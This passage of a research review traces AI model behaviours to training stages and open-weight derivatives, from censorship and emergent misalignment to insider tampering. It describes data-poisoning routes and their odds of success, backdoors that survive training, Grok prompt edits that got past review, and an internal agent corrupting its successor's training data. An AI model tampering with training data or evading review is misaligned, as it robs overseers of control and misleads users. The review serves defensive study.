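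Some backdoors from fine-tuning survived an attempt to overwrite them, while some from pretraining disappeared after 20 steps. The models and methods differed, but the most likely reason for the different results is that Bouger and colleagues knew a trigger and the defender in the other experiments did not. Huang and colleagues also tested a defender who knew one of several triggers, and removing that backdoor disabled the others in 52 of 60 cases.

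### Reversing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that can follow narrow harmful fine-tuning, such as training on insecure code. It begins late in training, and several experiments suggest that it is very easy to reverse.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made the model misaligned. They then fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the researchers considered even those ambiguous. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent misaligned.

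On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not quite returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Unrelated good data had mostly stopped the misbehavior from spreading, but it did less to reduce the insecure coding that started it.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested more combinations, on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built 12 small datasets, each covering one subject, such as medicine, and one kind of request, such as a summary. They made a model misaligned by training it on bad answers from one dataset, then fine-tuned it on good answers from each of the 12. Most of the good datasets brought misalignment close to zero, regardless of which bad dataset had caused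 it.

The most dramatic figures may be misleading, however. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, misaligned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it on risky financial advice. Forty examples of safe advice seemed enough to realign it, and it stayed aligned when they tried to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. This is a good reason to distrust any exact count of the examples needed to realign a model, though it does not overturn the results for GPT-4o, which came from different data.

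Dubiński and colleagues found that even long retraining can fail to remove misalignment completely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. When they added a system prompt that asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the insecure code data, the rate rose tenfold, though only to 0.41 percent. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

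Wang and colleagues suggest why reversal is so quick. They found a pattern inside GPT-4o they call the "toxic persona". In the text they used to interpret it, the pattern responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthened the pattern, and directly weakening it reduced the misbehavior. If they are right, the good examples made a character from pretraining less active again but did not erase it, which would fit the persona selection theory.

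Askin and colleagues suggest that earlier safety training also makes misbehavior easier to remove. A misaligned model that learned from an aligned one recovered almost completely, but training in the other direction passed on only part of the misbehavior. All their models had gone through extensive safety training before the experiment, so the misaligned model may have returned to an earlier state.

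These 120 examples restored good conduct in a model that had shown it before, while the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* were an attempt to teach models facts they had never seen. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that late faults are much easier to remove than early ones. A fair comparison, which none of these experiments made, would introduce the same disposition in one model's pretraining and another's fine-tuning, then measure how much training it takes to remove it from each.

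The blackmail case comes closer to such a test, because the tendency was a disposition and probably came from pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues greatly reduced it with 3 million tokens of ethical advice. That is far more data than 120 short examples but tiny compared with pretraining, and they did not look for the smallest amount that would work.

### Late safeguards are easy to lose

A little training can quickly reverse emergent misalignment, so developers should expect it to undo good behaviors from fine-tuning too, including late safety training. Jain and colleagues warned in 2023 that fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task could accidentally remove its safety training. Circuit breaking, for example, failed after further training on harmless text.

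This matters less when the developer keeps the weights. The developer then controls all further training, except any fine-tuning it sells to customers, so it can repeat its tests after each round and restore any safeguard that has weakened. Suppression may be enough in that case, if the tests include prompts resembling the data that caused the problem. When the weights are open, other people do the later training, and the developer can't recall the model. *Exclusive Unlearning* therefore recommends its method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterward.

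For dangerous knowledge, the stage at which a developer adds a safeguard is a good predictor of how long the safeguard will last. O'Brien and colleagues got the best overall results by combining filtering with circuit breaking. But a developer has to choose what to filter before pretraining, so filtering is possible only for dangers it can name in advance. It can list risky topics in biology, but it probably wouldn't have anticipated a problem with goblins.

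## Which behaviors pass into models built on open weights?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people build new models from them, and these can inherit the original's faults. The stage that produced a fault is a fairly good guide to whether it will be inherited, because the weights carry the effects of all the training behind them but don't include the developer's system prompt. This guide fails when people train a new model on an older model's answers, which can reflect the effects of any stage, including the system prompt.

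### Four ways to build on a model

The simplest derivative is a copy. Many people publish copies in quantized form, with each weight rounded to fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A copy keeps the effects of every training stage, though quantization alters them slightly.

A fine-tuned model's behavior depends on which version its maker started from. Many developers release both a base model and a chat version. A model built on the chat version starts with the effects of both pretraining and post-training, while one built on the base model starts with only those of pretraining. The maker's own training may then weaken some of these effects. Safeguards added late in training are especially easy to lose, while gaps in knowledge left by filtering the pretraining data are much more likely to last.

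Fine-tuning rarely changes the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared tokenizers on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. With Qwen 2.5's tokenizer, the Hindi text takes about five times as many tokens as the English. A Hindi chatbot built on Qwen 2.5 inherits this inefficiency unless its maker replaces the tokenizer and retrains the part of the model that reads tokens.

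Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Suppose two models come from the same base model with weights θ, and fine-tuning changed those weights by d₁ in one and d₂ in the other. An equal average gives:

merged weights = θ + ½d₁ + ½d₂

Averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base keeps the effects of pretraining, which both models share, but halves the weight changes from each model's fine-tuning. Half the weight change need not produce half the behavior, so the maker has to test the merged model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes earlier work in which researchers added the weight changes from one model's instruction training to another model with the same architecture. The second model then showed the trained behavior too. A merge can therefore introduce a fault from fine-tuning that the maker never ran.

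The last route is distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's outputs. It copies no weights, so it also works between unrelated models. It can also spread the effects of a system prompt. For example, when OpenAI reused answers from training, mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

### Censorship in Chinese models

Political censorship in Chinese open-weight models is a good test of these routes because many developers outside China build on these models. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values". According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, providers must also submit a 2,000-question test, and the model must handle at least 90 percent of the questions acceptably, by refusing or staying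 within approved limits.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 60 percent (BaiChuan), 36 percent (DeepSeek), 32 percent (Ernie Bot) and 10 percent (ChatGLM) of the time, while the five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also gave completely inaccurate answers more often, up to 22 percent of the time for DeepSeek, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

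Censored Chinese text in the training data could explain some of this. If it were the main cause, the models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. All the models refused more in Chinese, but Pan and Xu found that the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The models also differed much less on 30 less sensitive topics. This suggests that the companies restricted political answers deliberately, though the study is observational and can't prove it. ChatGLM refused least, possibly because it came out before the rules took effect, but its academic origins might also explain the difference.

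Pan and Xu queried the models through programming interfaces, so their figures don't show how much of the censorship is in the weights. Some of it is clearly in separate filters, which would not come with downloaded weights. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested five Chinese chat services in March 2025 with 80 sensitive questions, each asked in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Some filters blocked questions before the model could answer, and other filters blocked its search results or its reply. Sometimes the service withheld a nearly complete answer after it had reached the user's computer.

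DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, censors itself even without them. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as harmful. In 97 percent of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and recited a positive statement about China. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan "has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory".

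That collection includes only questions that R1 censored, so the researchers also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics. A company that runs R1 on its own computers with its own system prompt therefore still gets the censorship.

It is less clear how much of the censorship in newer models comes from their weights. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 replaced about one answer in three with official Chinese positions, and DeepSeek V3.2 about one in four, even when the question had nothing to do with China. On the ten most affected topics, the four models did this in an average of 24 percent of answers in English and 59 percent in Mandarin. An AI model scored the answers. CEIAS sent the questions through OpenRouter, which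 passes requests to various hosting companies that may add their own system prompts. Running the downloaded weights without a system prompt would show how much of the behavior a derivative could inherit.

### Base model or post-training?

If the censorship entered in post-training, a developer can avoid most of it by starting from the base model. If it entered in pretraining, the base model has it too.

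A comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests that post-training matters a lot. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as its general-purpose V3. Naseh and colleagues gave V3 the 10,030 questions, and it censored 13 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they had picked questions that R1 failed on, but R1 was so consistent on new questions that this selection can't explain most of the gap.

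In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for censorship inside the models. They fine-tuned a public model they trusted until its internal activity matched that of a suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then ran both models on 518 groups of other prompts and looked for groups where the two still differed, because those differences may point to behavior in the suspect model that the ordinary prompts didn't reveal.

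For Qwen2.5-7B, the group of prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out most, at 4 to 5 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, depending on the measure. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the same group was in the top 5 percent, but only 0.9 to 1.8 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Both signals were weaker than those from the models with planted backdoors.

The paper is inconsistent about which models it tested. Its appendix says that both suspect models were base models, "not even instruction tuned", but then describes training Qwen's base model to match the finished, instruction-tuned version and finding that the two still differed on Chinese politics. If the first description is right, the censorship is already in the base model and every derivative starts with it, whereas the second implies that post-training introduced it. The second is more likely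 for Qwen, because Haselhorst and colleagues also compared Llama 2's base and finished versions as a control, found no such difference, and concluded that the effect was specific to Qwen's post-training. They add that such a comparison can't show whether anyone intended the effect.

Zhong and Raghunathan provide further evidence for post-training. They compared the weights of three finished models with those of their base models to see what fine-tuning had emphasized, and found that it included "Chinese ideological content". Two of the models, Llama and OLMo, are American, so this emphasis probably came from the third, Qwen 2.5.

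Pretraining seems to contribute the ability to reproduce official phrases, which is very different from reciting them in place of an answer, as R1 does. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* study of state propaganda that found more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media 3 to nearly 10 percent of the time. An American base model can therefore absorb some official wording from the web, so developers don't escape this by avoiding Chinese models.

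### Training on R1's answers

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1. They are a natural test of whether distillation passes on censorship, but two groups of researchers got very different results.

Naseh and colleagues found that the six models censored only 0.15 to 0.30 percent of the 10,030 questions. The 70-billion-parameter version, built on Llama, had the lowest rate. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a model of the same size and origin. It refused requests in every category of Chinese politics they identified, from Taiwan to the pandemic, while the original Llama 3.3 refused none of them.

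Rager and colleagues used a program that searches for forbidden topics, starting from terms the model lists as sensitive. It counts a topic as forbidden if the model fails on at least half of about six requests. This search will find refusals that a fixed set of questions misses, but that hardly seems enough to explain such different results. Llama 3.3 answered these questions, so the refusals, however common they are, probably came from R1's answers.

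Naseh and colleagues then tested how little censored text it takes to make a model censor its answers. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science barely changed. It also began to censor other sensitive topics. When all the censored examples used the same refusal, ten were enough to make the model censor its answers to 98.5 percent of questions about Taiwan.

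A developer who trains on another model's answers should therefore check those answers for censorship before training. A few dozen censored answers are easy to miss among hundreds of thousands, and testing the trained model on mathematics or coding would not reveal them.

### How completely did R1 1776 remove the censorship?

In 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer the questions R1 avoids. The company identified about 300 censored topics and built a training set of 40,000 prompts around them. The model card, *R1 1776*, describes the model as unbiased, accurate and factual, and reports a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages.

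Independent tests partly support this. Retraining made R1 1776 willing to answer but did not make its answers reliable. The model censored none of the 10,030 questions when Naseh and colleagues ran them through Perplexity's service. They also got the original R1 to answer nearly all the questions and had two OpenAI models judge which answers were more factual. GPT-4.1 picked the original R1's answers 58 percent of the time, and o3 picked them 62.5 percent. In one case, GPT-4.1 faulted R1 1776 for saying that the dissident Qin Yongmin had been a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

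The censorship could also come back. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 with 16 bits per weight and with 8. The 16-bit version discussed Chinese politics freely, but the 8-bit version refused to discuss ten groups of topics. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, it gave the same kind of stock refusal as R1. Perplexity had tested the 16-bit version but was serving the 8-bit one to customers. The company fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

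The retraining evidently suppressed the censorship without erasing it, since rounding the weights (quantization) was enough to bring it back. Quantized copies are very common, so anyone who corrects an open model should test the compressed versions that people will run. R1 1776 is also only one more derivative of R1, so releasing it did not change the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

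### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even if a developer removes every censored answer from a training set, the remaining answers might still pass on a trait of the model that wrote them. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though those outputs are unrelated to the trait. In the original experiment, as Askin and colleagues describe it, a teacher with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers developed the same preference. Numbers, code or written-out reasoning from a misaligned teacher passed on misalignment in the same way.

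This happens mainly when both models share a base model. A plausible explanation is that the numbers carry faint statistical traces of the teacher's weights. When a student starts from nearly the same weights, learning to reproduce the numbers moves its weights toward the teacher's, which also makes its responses about owls more like the teacher's. For a student built on a different base model, the same numbers would have no particular connection to owls.

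Askin and colleagues found that a student model can pick up misalignment from its teacher without training on the teacher's text. In one of their methods, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given each token. This method passed on misalignment more strongly than having the student imitate the teacher's answers. The teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most, while the training data determined how much of it passed to the student. Every student started from the same model as its teacher, so the experiments don't test how much the shared base matters.

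Later training can also reverse an inherited trait. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, briefly trained a small Qwen model on numbers from a copy that favored owls, then continued training without those numbers in three different ways. Xu compared how strongly this model and one trained on neutral numbers favored an owl answer over a reference answer. On a logarithmic scale, the average difference over seven runs was +0.658 after one continuation, −0.658 after another and +0.008 after the third. The first figure means the model favored the owl answer nearly twice as strongly as the comparison model did.

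Xu had designed those continuations to pull in different directions. With 42 ordinary continuations, which used randomly ordered data, the effect was positive in 29 and negative in 13. A developer therefore can't assume that a student will show a trait just because the teacher had it. The models were very small and the training runs were short, and larger models may behave differently.

Subliminal learning is a particular concern for open weights because many derivatives share a base model. A developer who fine-tunes one Qwen model on another's answers meets the main condition for it, even if the answers look harmless.

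### No recall for released weights

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) report in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosted more than two million of them by August 2025. Zhong and Raghunathan report that in July 2025 the site offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B. Câmara argues that most models used outside the United States and China, including many presented as national projects, derive from a few model families. His own measurements cover tokenizers, not behavior, and he founded a company that is developing an alternative.

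Many users get these models from intermediaries. lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' models in ready-to-run form, accounted for 16.4 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. DeepSeek's own page accounted for 9.6 percent.

The developer of an open-weights model can publish a corrected version and take down the old one, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. OpenAI could undo the flattering GPT-4o update in about a day because it ran the model itself. Anyone who fine-tuned the old version of an open model can't just swap in the new weights, because that would discard the fine-tuning. They have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model and test it again, and they may also have legal duties to consider.

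Old versions can stay in use for years. Longpre and colleagues found that models from before 2023 still receive a disproportionate share of downloads, mostly because outdated software keeps fetching them automatically. Developers who build on open models also have less information for tracing a fault than they once did, because models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

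### One flaw, 1,000 derivatives

Suppose a developer releases a base model and a chat version, and other people make 1,000 derivatives. They make 600 by fine-tuning the chat version, 300 by fine-tuning the base model and 100 by merging the chat version with another model from the same base. Assume that every maker writes a new system prompt, that nobody trains on the chat version's answers, and that no maker's fine-tuning happens to affect the flaw. With these invented figures, the flaw spreads as follows:

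| Source of the flaw | 600 from the chat version | 300 from the base model | 100 merged models | Total affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's system prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat version's fine-tuning | 600 | 0 | 0 to 100 | 600 to 700 |
| Pretraining | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |

The developer can fix a flaw in the system prompt by editing the prompt, and nobody else has to do anything. Correcting a flaw in the chat version's fine-tuning protects only future derivatives. If one in five makers of existing derivatives still maintains their model and repairs it, between 480 and 560 flawed models remain in circulation, compared with 800 for a pretraining flaw.

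The pretraining flaw affects more models, and fixing them all is difficult because 1,000 separate makers have to find out about it and act. It isn't necessarily harder to repair in each model. The number of models is also a poor measure of harm, since one popular derivative may have more users than all the others combined.

The least realistic assumption is that nobody trains on the chat version's answers. Suppose 50 of the 300 makers who started from the base model trained on them. A flaw from the chat version's fine-tuning could reach up to 750 derivatives. If the developer's system prompt was in place when the chat version generated those answers, a flaw in the prompt could reach up to 50 derivatives instead of none. Editing the prompt would not fix those derivatives.

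## Who inside a developer could have put the behavior there?

Suppose a writing assistant starts recommending one publishing house to every author who asks it for advice. Knowing which stage caused this narrows the list of suspects, because different people have access to each stage. If the cause is text on the public web, anyone who can post there could be responsible. If it is a fine-tuning dataset, the person probably works for the developer or one of its suppliers. If it is a line in the system prompt, the only suspects are the people who can edit that file, and any of them could have added the line in a minute.

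The behavior may also be unintentional. The publishing house might just advertise a lot, and nobody at OpenAI set out to make its models mention goblins. We can use the stage to identify who could have caused a behavior, but we need other evidence to show that anyone did so on purpose.

### Access and traces at each stage

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, analyze how someone could secretly change a model, who might try, and which safeguards would help. Most of the checks in this table are ones they propose:

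| Where the change is made | Access needed | Precision | Traces | Checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining text | None for public web pages; inside access for the developer's stored copy | Low from outside, higher from inside | The text itself, plus its web address and date if the developer recorded them | Filters, records of sources, storage that nobody can quietly alter |
| Post-training data and graders | Usually an employee, contractor or data supplier | High | The examples, and logs of who changed them | Approval by more than one person, scrutiny of suppliers, tests at every checkpoint |
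| Finished weights | The systems that store or run the model | High | A file that differs from the approved one | Comparing the file's fingerprint with the approved version's |
| System prompt | Permission to edit one file | Exact wording, with less control over its effects | The text, the edit history and a sudden change in answers | Review before release, publication, monitoring of answers |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code computed from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so a developer can use it to check that its servers are running the approved model. Checking that nobody interfered with the training is much harder, because the weights change at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving a detailed record of each step, but they expect the storage needed to be a major obstacle.

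Some safeguards also have drawbacks. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing work on the data filters among separate teams, so that no single insider understands the whole system. They concede that this slows the work, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who do know the whole system.

### Outside attacks are easy to attempt and hard to aim

An outsider can try to influence pretraining by posting text where a developer's web crawler, the program that collects pages, might find it. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control whether the text passes the filters, gets selected for training or has the intended effect. But in one case they describe, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone, placed text in public code repositories. The text later became training data for DeepSeek's R1 and let users get around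 the model's safety training.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for one route, the comment sections of websites. They worked with saved copies of web pages, so they did not post anything on real sites. Comments appeared on 3.4 percent of the pages. When the researchers put their own text in place of those comments, 71.9 percent of it survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 percent of what remained passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page would end up in the training data is therefore:

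0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 percent

This is a small chance, but web collections are so large that even a small fraction of their pages can matter. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used for Olmo 3. Planting a behavior may also take few documents. In experiments that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues also examined online advertisements, but found that the ads' content never reached the plain text used for training.

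Getting text into the data does not guarantee the intended effect. Graf and colleagues trained small models on planted text that favored one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. The models came to favor the chosen company, but clean fine-tuning weakened the preference, more so in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 percent. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that lasted through later training, although they designed it without using any knowledge of that training. It is therefore hard to aim for a particular effect through the data, but an attacker whose text gets through can sometimes achieve quite a precise result.

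Banerjee and Aarne think post-training data is a better target for someone with inside access. Most of it is private, and an insider can see how the developer checks it. They also think developers probably vet this data less rigorously than web text, because they expect attacks from the public internet and may underestimate their own staff. This is plausible, but they cite no survey of what developers do.

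### Two edits to Grok's prompt

The two best-documented cases of insiders changing a chatbot's behavior involve a system prompt. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also replies to posts on his social network, X.

In February 2025, X users noticed a new line in Grok's prompt, which xAI let users read. The line told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk had not been involved. eWeek reports that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed the change.

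The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. That day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about violence against white farmers. It did so even when users asked about video games, baseball and the renaming of the streaming service Max (Newsday, 2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about South African farmers.

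Golbeck thought someone had "hard-coded" the response, because the answers made nearly identical points and chatbots' answers usually vary. She also thought that person had made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. Whoever edited the system prompt could choose the exact words of the instruction but evidently could not limit its effect to relevant conversations.

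The timing also suggested that the prompt was the cause. A new pretraining run would have taken weeks, while this behavior appeared and stopped within about a day. However, a switch to different weights can be just as sudden, so the timing alone could not rule that out.

Grok's own explanations are not good evidence of where the behavior came from, because a language model can invent an account of its instructions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok told CNBC it had not been programmed to promote the theory. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in other replies Grok claimed to have instructions to treat the theory as real.

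By Thursday the replies had stopped, and late that night xAI published its explanation. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account on X, which had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company said this broke its policies and that it had investigated thoroughly. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". The company promised to:

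- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change
- add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review
- set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed

In February, reviewers missed the change, so more careful reviewers might have stopped it. In May, someone bypassed review, so xAI needed software that would block the release of an unreviewed prompt. The monitoring team could only shorten an incident that the other measures had failed to prevent.

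The company did not name the person responsible, say what happened to them, quote the line or explain how they had bypassed the review. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* points out that the statement did not directly say an employee had made the edit, although the promised checks on employees imply it. Gizmodo speculated that Musk might have been behind the change but acknowledged it had no proof.

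The full extent of the edit's effects is also unclear. On May 15, Grok cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that a broad instruction to distrust mainstream accounts could explain both episodes, but its evidence for such an instruction was Grok's description of its own prompt. xAI had not said whether the episodes were connected when The Decoder wrote about them.

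### What a published prompt can reveal

Publishing a prompt lets outsiders catch a bad line that reviewers missed, as they did in February, and see changes that the company approved. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters tested past versions of Grok's prompt with 41 political questions. They found that xAI's changes had moved the answers on X to the right, sometimes after Musk had complained about them. Outside scrutiny matters most when a company's leaders want the change, because employees who review prompts may not feel able to refuse their leaders.

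A published system prompt does not show what data a model was trained on. Two models can run under the same harmless prompt even if only one learned from planted examples, and someone reading the prompt could not tell them apart. Publishing Grok's prompts, the first measure xAI promised, would therefore not have caught a change to Grok's fine-tuning data.

The Decoder reports that in tests from April 2025, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The publication suspects that xAI used other controls, such as fine-tuning. A routine model update or different search results might also explain the change, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to disclose its other controls too.

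A published system prompt also has to be complete and current. When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, it blamed a prompt with a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this line was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. The company was updating that history by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically. Otherwise, whoever changes the live prompt can leave the public copy unchanged.

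Of the eight developers that Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covers, only Anthropic and xAI were publishing their system prompts in November 2025. Anthropic's published prompts covered its website and mobile apps but not the service it sells to programmers, and Willison had found that they left out the descriptions of the model's tools. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks those who sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but that report goes to a regulator, so users can't use it to spot a bad line themselves.

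### Who is likely to try?

Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely to tamper with a model, because they have strong motives, large budgets and a record of sabotaging other important technologies. They rate insiders as moderately likely to do so, because insiders already have access and know where monitoring is weak, but risk prosecution. They think terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed. They leave ordinary criminals off the main list because theft and ransomware pay better.

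These ratings are judgments by Banerjee and Aarne, who give no probabilities and did not calculate the ratings from a count of past attacks. The groups also overlap, since a government may recruit an employee. If a suspicious change to a fine-tuning dataset required inside access, a foreign government could still be responsible.

Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives. A chief executive can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. They fear that a chief executive could give a very capable model a secret loyalty, so that it would serve the executive's interests in many situations without needing a trigger. They cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents. Those cases show that people at the top of a company can deceive outsiders for years, but they are only loosely comparable to secretly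 training a model.

Junior staff can do damage too, because they often work directly with the data and training code and attract less attention than executives. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. The report relies on a Chinese news account relayed by Reuters and says little is known about the incident.

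### When the stage points to the wrong person

A behavior traced to post-training may have come from someone outside the developer. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that instruction and preference data often come from third parties and that developers cannot always verify them. Most of the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3's reasoning model, for example, came from outside the Allen Institute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) warns that attackers could infiltrate outside contractors that supply fine-tuning data.

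Ordinary users can also influence post-training. Users' ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people, and those users didn't need access to OpenAI's systems or a desire for a flattering model to have this effect. Banerjee and Aarne argue that post-training attacks generally need an insider, but they acknowledge user feedback as an exception and warn that outsiders could deliberately abuse it.

A behavior traced to pretraining could still have come from an employee. Employees collect the web text, write the filters and add synthetic documents, so any of them might be able to change the data after it arrives. An outsider can gain the same access with a stolen account, and the logs would then show an employee's name beside a change the employee never made.

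AI agents are another kind of insider. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, warn that a model used inside a company could corrupt the data, training code or graders for its successor. If the logs recorded only the employee who started the agent, the developer would blame the wrong culprit. To tell whether the employee or the agent was responsible, the developer would have to record the agent's actions and the instructions it received.

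Even a system prompt can mislead an investigator. Banerjee and Aarne point out that if a model has a backdoor, a line in the prompt may contain the trigger. Deleting the line would stop the behavior, and a developer who looked no further might blame the prompt's editor, who may have written the line innocently, and leave the backdoor in the weights.

The hardest distinction is between authorized and unauthorized changes. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that users saw a renewed shift to the right in Grok's answers after a change to its prompt. The new instructions told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. The shift looked much like the effect of a rogue edit, but the answers could not show who had approved the change. Finding that out requires the company's approval records, which outsiders rarely see.

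Knowing which stage a behavior came from is most useful for deciding which records to check first. For a prompt, the developer can start with the edit history and approvals. For post-training, it needs to know who supplied each batch of data and who changed it afterwards. For pretraining, a page's address and date may help identify who posted the text, and comparing the page with the stored copy may show whether someone later changed the text. The behavior could still have an innocent explanation until those records rule it out.

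### Reporting on insider safeguards

Outsiders know little about how well developers guard against their own staff. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report regularly to regulators on this, covering the means, motive and opportunity that a harmful insider would need.

For means, a developer would report how much its internal models could help someone cause harm, compared with publicly available models. For motive, it would describe background checks for high-risk jobs, how it identifies and handles worrying behavior by staff, and any violations of security rules, including those where it found no malicious intent.

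For opportunity, the developer would report roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, such as using an internal model, fine-tuning it or handling its weights, and how many can use versions with weaker safety filters. It would also cover items such as logging, approval by several people for sensitive operations, training against manipulation and coercion, past breaches, and tests in which someone plays an insider working with a foreign intelligence service.

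Delaney and colleagues recommend putting these details in a confidential annex, because publishing them could help a malicious insider. This is sensible, but the public then has to trust the regulator to judge the safeguards. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the regulator's ability to assess the reports limits how useful they are. Their recommendations go beyond current industry practice, especially on insiders.

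In a February 2026 risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic said that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" for its security standard at the time, and that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. An admission like this helps outsiders judge how far to trust a developer's claim that nobody tampered with its model.

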